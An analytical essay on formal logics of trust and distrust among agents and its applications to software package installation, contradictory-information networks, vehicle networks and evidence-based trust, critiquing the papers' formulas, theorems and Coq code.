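Multiplication makes a conflict look milder when it involves more opinions. If ten opinions held at 0.9 jointly contradict a message with conviction 0.9, the product is only about 0.31, so Alice could accept the message even though she is confident of every opinion against it.

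Each agent has three thresholds, which determine what happens after it reads a message:

- **Conflict:** if the inconsistency value is no higher than this threshold, the agent trusts the message and adds it to its profile.
- **Frequency:** if the conflict is too great, the agent compares this threshold with the message's share of everything written so far. It distrusts the message if the share is no higher than the threshold, and otherwise accepts it and gives up the opinions that stand in the way.
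- **Adoption:** an agent that has accepted a message also signs it as its own opinion if the message's conviction value is above this threshold, unless it already holds the same opinion at least as strongly. Otherwise it only records that it agrees with the sender.

The logic also specifies which premises to give up when several jointly cause a conflict, which the 2020 rules left open. The agent drops all the members of every minimal set whose product exceeds the conflict threshold. If Bob's message about the train prevails, Alice gives up both her belief that no train leaves at five on Sundays and her belief that today is Sunday. Doneda and colleagues accept this loss of information because the agent then does not have to judge which opinion to keep.

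### Four experts, three thresholds

Their main example uses four of the Italian experts. Let φ be "the situation concerning SARS-CoV-2 is critical". Each expert writes one opinion, after which A reads B's message and the other three read A's:

| Expert | Opinion | Conflict threshold | Frequency threshold | Adoption threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ¬φ at 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 | distrusts B |
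| B | φ at 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | distrusts A |
| C | ¬φ at 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 | trusts A, keeps own opinion at 0.6 |
| D | ¬φ at 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | trusts A, raises own opinion to 0.9 |

When A reads φ from B, the inconsistency value is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which exceeds A's conflict threshold of 0.6. B's message is one of four, and 1/4 is below A's frequency threshold of 0.4, so A distrusts it. B rejects A's message in the same way. C and D already agree with A, so there is no conflict. Only D adopts A's opinion at full strength, because A's conviction of 0.9 exceeds D's adoption threshold but not C's.

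Trust no longer guarantees consistency. If D had read B's message, the inconsistency value would have been 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, below D's high conflict threshold, so D would have trusted φ while still holding ¬φ.

The example illustrates the logic but does not test it. Doneda and colleagues estimated the conviction values from newspaper quotations, for instance giving C a lower value because C said "seems". They then chose the thresholds that best fitted the actual debate. A good fit was almost certain, because they had twelve thresholds to adjust and only four responses to reproduce.

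### What repetition can do

Repeating a message can be enough to change A's mind, as a variation that is not in the paper shows. Suppose B posts the same opinion again before A reads it. The frequency rises to 2/5, which equals A's threshold of 0.4 but does not exceed it, so A still distrusts the message. If B posts it once more, the frequency is 3/6, and A drops ¬φ even though B has offered no new evidence. A then adopts φ, because B's conviction of 0.8 is above A's adoption threshold of 0.7. B's own frequency threshold is 0.8, so A would have to post twelve more times to change B's mind.

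Agreement among several experts has no such effect. Three of the four experts hold ¬φ, yet B reads A's message with a frequency of only 1/4, because the count includes only identical opinions with the same signature and conviction value. Three experts who reach the same conclusion independently therefore have less influence than one who repeats it three times. Messages on other subjects also affect the result, because the total includes every message. If the four experts had each also posted one comment about football, B's three postings would have made up 3/10 of the total, and A would have kept ¬φ.

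Doneda and colleagues base this design on psychology. People tend to believe a claim more readily the more often they encounter it, a finding they trace to research on wartime rumours in 1945. They hope to use the logic to study propaganda and filter bubbles, where a model of gullibility is useful. In a program that has to decide what to accept, the same rule would be a vulnerability, since anyone who can post automatically can raise a claim's frequency at will.

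Doneda and colleagues propose multiplying the frequency by a weight for the sender's influence on the reader, to capture different relationships between agents. If B had a weight of 0.5 with A, B would need twelve extra postings instead of two. With a weight of 0.4 or less, no amount of repetition would work, because the weighted frequency could never exceed A's threshold. But an influential sender may be unreliable, and the logic would need a way to set the weights. Another plan is to combine the logic with the citation ranking, which would bring in that ranking's weaknesses.

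### Two certainties make a half

The logic also assigns values to compound opinions. If Alice holds φ with value x and ψ with value y, she holds "φ and ψ" with value xy/(x + y). Doneda and colleagues use this formula instead of the more obvious product xy because they also want to work backwards from the value of a conjunction and one of its parts to the value of the other part. With products, this would mean dividing, which can give a result above 1. Their formula, combined with some conditions on the backward step, keeps every value between 0 and 1.

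Under this formula, Alice can never write a conjunction that she has formed from two opinions of her own. If she is fully convinced of both φ and ψ, her conviction in "φ and ψ" is 1 × 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. This is the highest value the formula can give, and agents can only write opinions above 0.5. Alice can even write the negation of a conjunction when she believes both parts. If she holds φ and ψ at 0.9 each, she holds their conjunction at 0.45 and therefore "not both φ and ψ" at 0.55, which is above the threshold. The pandemic example avoids the problem because it contains only a single statement and its negation.

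Doneda and colleagues define "or" and "if … then" through conjunction and negation, so these inherit the problem. With convictions of only 0 and 1, their formulas give:

| φ | ψ | φ and ψ | φ or ψ | if φ then ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | undefined | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | undefined |
| 0 | 0 | undefined | 0.5 | 1 |

Six of the twelve results differ from the classical truth tables. In three cases the value is 0.5, and in the other three the formula would divide by zero.

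This matters for Theorem 4.2, which is supposed to link the logic to classical logic. The theorem states that if a derivation has one agent and uses only the values 0 and 1, its conclusion also follows classically. The printed proof includes a case in which φ and ψ at 1 yield "φ and ψ" at 1, but this case never arises under the logic's own formula. The theorem still holds, because a derivation that contains 0.5 falls outside its conditions and the remaining steps are classically valid. But it no longer covers the step from φ and ψ to "φ and ψ", one of the most basic in classical logic. A conservative extension of classical logic would have to keep every classical inference, so the system is not one, although Doneda and colleagues describe it as such "in a sense".

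Their other results concern the system's internal agreement. Theorem 4.1 shows that if the values in a profile fit together, the logical rules cannot give one formula two different values. Theorem 4.3 extends this to derivations that also involve reading and trusting, provided that all values are 0 or 1 and the profile is classically consistent. Theorems 5.1 and 5.2 state soundness and completeness, which together mean that the rules derive exactly the opinions agents hold in the models. But the models use the same thresholds and frequencies as the rules, and an agent's opinions at each moment include whatever the logical rules would let it derive. The match therefore confirms that two descriptions of one procedure agree, but gives no independent reason to think the procedure is good.

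Even that match needs a correction, because the paper contains two different formulas for the value of ψ when it is derived from "if φ then ψ" and φ. When both premises have the value 1, the formula in the proof of Theorem 4.1 correctly gives ψ the value 1, but the formula in the definition of the models gives 0. Soundness and completeness require the same formula in both places, and only the one in the proof is compatible with the rest of the system.

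## What have the applications shown about trustworthy computing?

Primiero and his co-authors have applied these logics to software installation, to networks in which contradictory claims spread, and to communication between vehicles. Software installation is the most developed application, and it suits the logic because installing a program already involves finding a package, deciding to accept it and putting it on the machine.

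### Installing software with as little trust as possible

A package manager, such as apt on the free operating system Debian, installs a program together with the other packages it depends on. Some come from official repositories and others from repositories that the user has authorised. But an authorised repository may depend on further repositories, whose packages then reach the machine although the user never chose them. This is the problem of Alice, Bob and Carol again, and Boender and colleagues translate it into SecureND:

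| In the logic | In software installation |
|---|---|
| agent | repository |
| message | package |
| profile | the packages installed on the user's machine |
| Read | querying a repository for a package |
| Trust | adding the package to the profile, for example by accepting its repository's key |
| Write | installing the package |

The minimum install problem is to install a package while bringing in the fewest or smallest additional packages. Primiero and his coauthors adapt it into the Minimally Trusted Install Problem, where the goal is to require the fewest transitively trusted packages from external repositories.

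The algorithm gives each derivation a score. A package that is already available scores 0, and so does reading. Each trust step adds 1. Installing a package scores the sum of reading and trusting it, and joining two packages with "and" adds their scores.

Suppose a user wants an audio player from repository B. The player needs a decoder, which both C and D offer. C's decoder needs a library from E, while D's needs only what the user already has. For each external package, reading scores 0, trusting scores 1 and installing therefore scores 1:

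| Package | Route through C | Route through D |
|---|---|---|
| player, from B | 1 | 1 |
| decoder, from C or D | 1 | 1 |
| library, from E | 1 | not needed |
| **Total** | **3** | **2** |

The user should take the route through D. The score counts all external packages equally, so two packages from an unknown developer would also score better than three from a reputable one. The algorithm only compares routes, so the user needs another tool to find them.

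The algorithm has a more serious problem with scoring dependencies. The table joins the packages with "and", but Boender and colleagues express dependencies with "if … then". When their algorithm derives ψ from "if φ then ψ" and φ, it takes the smaller of the two premises' scores instead of their sum. Suppose the user trusts the player on condition that the decoder is there, which scores 1, and then trusts D's decoder, which also scores 1. The result is 1, although the derivation contains two trust steps. The route through C also scores 1, so the scores no longer distinguish the two routes. Adding the premises' scores would solve this.

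The model also makes the simplifying assumption that every dependency runs between two different repositories, although a repository can stand for a single package where necessary. Dependencies between two repositories must also all run in the same direction, so if a package in repository B needs one in repository C, no package in C may need one in B.

Boender and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal still needs evaluation and suggest testing it on a real system. They also suggest applying it to web certificates, where a cautious user would want to authorise as few intermediate authorities as possible. That would reduce the number of authorities Edwina has to trust in Christianson's example, but she would still have to trust those that remain.

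### Removing software

Primiero and Boender (2018), in *Negative trust for conflict resolution in software management*, apply distrust and mistrust to packages that conflict. They split the older "uninstall problem", which asks how few packages one must remove to make room for a new one, into two:

- **Mistrusted uninstall:** if the user wants a package that conflicts with the profile, which installed packages have to go?
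- **Distrusted uninstall:** if the user refuses a package, which other packages can the machine still install?

Their example is a machine with Tor, a program for anonymous communication. Tor conflicts with libssl0.9.8, an obsolete version of a security library, so the user distrusts that version. According to their theorem on distrust, the machine can install exactly those packages that do not depend, directly or indirectly, on the distrusted one. Tor can be installed because it can use a newer version of the library.

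The user then wants to install Hedgewars, a game that needs a newer version of libc6, a basic library that Tor also uses. Under the theorem on mistrust, the user has to remove the installed packages that conflict with the new one, along with everything that depends on them. Packages that the new one needs are exempt. Primiero and Boender conclude that installing the game puts Tor at risk, and that a good package manager should warn the user.

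The same example shows that the theorem on distrust is too permissive. Hedgewars does not depend on libssl0.9.8, so the theorem implies that the machine can install it. But Hedgewars needs a version of libc6 that conflicts with the profile. The theorem needs the further condition that the package conflicts with nothing else on the machine.

The example also seems a poor fit for the real case behind it. In the error log that Primiero and Boender reproduce, the installation failed because the new libc6 would have overwritten a manual page belonging to a third package, belocs-locales-bin. On that evidence, the user should mistrust belocs-locales-bin rather than Tor.

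Many tools already find conflicts between packages with SAT solvers, programs that search for a way to satisfy a set of logical conditions. Primiero and Boender argue that a solver can only determine whether a package is installable, whereas their logic can also be used to reject an installable package that has a security flaw or an untrusted source. Ideally, they would use the solver for dependencies and conflicts and the logic for provenance. However, the rule for distrust requires a conflict with the profile, and a security flaw does not create one by itself. An administrator would first have to identify the flaw and record it as a conflict before the logic could be used to determine which other packages it affects.

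### What the Coq code certifies

Both papers include code for the proof checker Coq. It represents the logic's rules as a data type, so Coq accepts a derivation only if every step follows a rule. The main theorem of the 2015 paper applies SecureND's cut elimination to software. Under the same conditions on rank and trust, installing a package with imports from other repositories is equivalent to installing it with everything already in the profile.

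Coq checks that a derivation follows the logic's rules, not that the software is safe. It can therefore accept a derivation that installs a package containing malware, if the package declares no conflicts.

The definitions in the code are also weaker than the logic they represent. The trust rule requires the profile to be well-formed after the package is added to it. In the 2015 code, "well-formed" means only that the profile is not empty, which is always true once a package has been added, so every readable package passes the test. The code also includes an axiom, which Coq accepts without proof, that a readable package can be added to the profile.

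The 2018 paper redefines a valid profile, but the definition as printed requires only that no package come immediately before one it depends on. It does not exclude conflicts, although the paper's informal definition excludes them all.

Primiero and Boender present the code as a proof of concept with "a first stab at the proofs". In 2018 they had no working version of the tool they had in mind, which would take a package and a profile, search for a proof that the installation is valid, and warn the user if it found none. The user could then either refuse the package or remove what conflicts with it.

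### Sceptical and lazy agents

A second line of work examines what happens when many agents follow such rules. Primiero, Raimondi and colleagues (2017), in *Trust and distrust in contradictory information transmission*, simulated networks of 10 to 300 agents in which one agent starts with a claim and another with its negation. They compared four types of network:

- **Total:** every agent has a link to every other, and all have the same rank.
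- **Linear:** the agents form a chain in order of rank.
- **Random:** links form at random, with at least one for each agent.
- **Scale-free:** a few agents have many links and most have few, as in social networks.

Sceptical agents check a message, at a cost, before they trust it, while lazy agents do not. Sceptical agents made up 20%, 50% or 80% of the total. When the simulation includes distrust, most lazy agents reject a message and adopt its opposite, even if they had no opinion before. In the 2020 logic, by contrast, only a conflicting message can lead to distrust.

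The first 240 runs, 30 for each of eight network sizes, each started from a new network and showed no systematic pattern in consensus or cost. Primiero and colleagues then let each network keep its trusted links from one run to the next, and based their conclusions on these later experiments.

In simulations without distrust, total networks reached consensus most often, and scale-free networks reached it more often than linear or random ones. In scale-free networks of up to 30 agents, the share of sceptics made little difference, and 13 to 23 of every 30 runs ended in consensus. Larger scale-free networks reached consensus most often when most agents were sceptical, but these networks also had the highest costs because every check adds to the total. Primiero and colleagues therefore recommend scepticism for those who want consensus and laziness for those who want to reduce costs.

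The recommendation about consensus does not hold once agents can distrust. With distrust, at most 9% of runs reached consensus, in networks of 40 agents, compared with 63% in networks of that size without distrust. Mostly sceptical networks reached consensus least often when distrust was possible.

The comparison also can't separate the effects of the number of sceptics and the share of them that actually checked. Only 5% of sceptics checked in the mostly lazy networks, compared with 95% in the balanced networks and all of them in the mostly sceptical ones.

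Even the result without distrust has little to do with whether a network settles on the truth. The model does not fix which of the two claims is true, so a check cannot expose a falsehood. Checking only adds to the cost, and the agent then accepts the message if it is consistent with what it already holds. A network can reach consensus on either claim, and the rank of the agents who started the claims had little influence on which one it chose. Networks that reached consensus settled on the higher-ranked agent's claim in at most 8 of 26 cases.

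In *A Proof-theoretic Trust and Reputation Model for VANET* (2017), Primiero, Raimondi and colleagues argue that simulations cannot rule out unsafe behaviour in networks of vehicles that warn each other about the road, and that formal proofs are necessary. In their model, a car checks whether a message, such as a report that the temperature is at least 5°C, is consistent with the car's own profile before passing it on. If the two conflict, the car accepts the message only if every car with a better reputation does. The researchers use cut elimination to show that a message can pass safely, meaning consistently, through any number of cars as long as each one makes this check. If the temperature report is wrong and no car along the way has a thermometer, all of them will still pass it on. A follow-up study in 2018 simulated a defence against malicious nodes. Doneda and colleagues list this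 study among the applications of the rules for distrust and mistrust.

### Consistency and reliability

The false temperature report illustrates a general objection to the consistency check, which compares a message only with the receiver's profile and does not factor in whether the sender is usually right.

As a result, agents with less knowledge trust more of what they are told. An agent with an empty profile will trust any report that is consistent in itself, whereas a meteorologist's profile contradicts many false weather reports. The order in which reports arrive also matters. If Alice hears a false report first, she trusts it, and the true report that follows then conflicts with her profile. She will reject the true report unless she chooses to mistrust what she already holds.

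One can defend the test on practical grounds, since Alice can always compare a message with her own information but often cannot find out whether it is true. This consistency check will also reject a bad package if her profile rules it out because of a known flaw. But these logics are propositional, so no formula can state a general policy such as "reject all unsigned packages", and someone would have to list the packages one by one. Primiero also notes that agents cannot send messages about which messages they trust or distrust, so Alice cannot use the logic to warn others about a source.

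Doneda and colleagues address the issue when they compare their graded logic with models that detect lies or record who has been honest. They concede that their mechanism "does not amount to either reliability or honesty" and call it a different way of selecting plausible information. This is reasonable for a model of how people form opinions, but it does not help someone decide whether to install a package, because malware can be popular and compatible with everything on the machine.

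### Trust based on evidence

Some related logics make trust depend on evidence. The one closest to (un)SecureND comes from D'Asaro, Genco and Primiero (2022), in *Checking trustworthiness of probabilistic computations in a typed natural deduction system*. They consider programs whose output varies from run to run, including the classifiers common in AI, and compare how often a result occurs with how often it should:

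```
   Γ ⊢ x : α_a     Δ ⊢ u_n : α_f     |a − f| ≤ ε(n)
  ──────────────────────────────────────────────────  trust
              Γ, Δ ⊢ Trust(u_n : α_f)
```

Here Γ describes the intended behaviour, under which the result α has probability a. The program u has run n times and produced α with frequency f. Its actual probabilities, Δ, may be unknown. The user trusts the program's output if the difference between a and f is no larger than ε(n), a tolerance that depends on n. Under a corresponding rule, the output is untrustworthy if the difference is larger.

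In one example, a gambler tests whether a die is fair. It lands on five in 5 of the first 10 rolls. The 95% confidence interval for the probability of a five runs from 0.19 to 0.81, which excludes the fair value of 1/6, so the gambler does not trust the die. Another 20 rolls produce 3 more fives, making 8 in 30. The interval now runs from 0.12 to 0.46, which includes 1/6, so the gambler trusts the die.

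Unlike the result of a consistency check against existing opinions, the result of this test can change as the program's record grows. But both methods have the weakness of favouring trust when there is little evidence. If the gambler rolls the die once and gets a five, the 95% interval runs from 0.025 to 1. It includes 1/6, so the gambler already trusts the die. The test also covers only one outcome at a time, so a die that shows the right number of fives but never a six would pass the test for fives.

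D'Asaro and colleagues also apply the rule to closed-source software that shortlists job applicants. They test for gender bias by comparing the share of women on the shortlist with their share of the Italian population. If 7 of 30 shortlisted applicants are women, the software fails. The user has to choose the standard of comparison, and the result can depend on that choice. If most applicants were men, software that treated everyone alike could fail this test. The rule also requires repeated runs and a known target, so Alice cannot use it to assess a single message about the Brussels train.

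In *A Logic of Knowledge and Justifications, with an Application to Computational Trust*, Genco (2024) holds that to trust a program with a task, an agent must know that there is a justification for the claim that the program can perform it. The logic does not require a statistical test. Genco compares justifications to evidence in court, which can support a claim without proving it. The logic also allows an agent to trust a program under one description and not under another. Someone may trust software from the official website but not a pirated copy with identical code, because they may not know that the code is identical.

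This matters for software repositories, where the same package can be available from several places. SecureND labels each package with its source, but its consistency check tests only the content. If the official copy fits the profile, so does the pirated one, and the user can trust both as long as both are readable. In Genco's logic, the user can have evidence for one copy but not the other.

Pezlar's proposal of November 2026 is stricter about how trust begins. Someone must first have witnessed a verification, and knowing that one exists is not enough. For example, nobody should trust a phone's navigation if no one has ever tested it. But trust does not in turn provide verification, since a user can trust the navigation without being able to repeat the test, and the navigation may still fail.

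Someone who trusts φ can also trust ψ if ψ is trustworthy given φ. This condition resembles the extra premise that Alice needed before she could write Carol's message. But for Pezlar the chain of trust starts with a verification, while in SecureND it can start with any message that fits the profile.

Primiero uses consistency as the test that a message has to pass, while Pezlar makes it an optional axiom that rules out trust in contradictions. If Alice trusts φ and φ is false, Pezlar's rules let her derive trust in a contradiction. With the axiom, that is impossible, so nothing she trusts can be false. A version of the logic in which trusted programs can fail must therefore omit the axiom.
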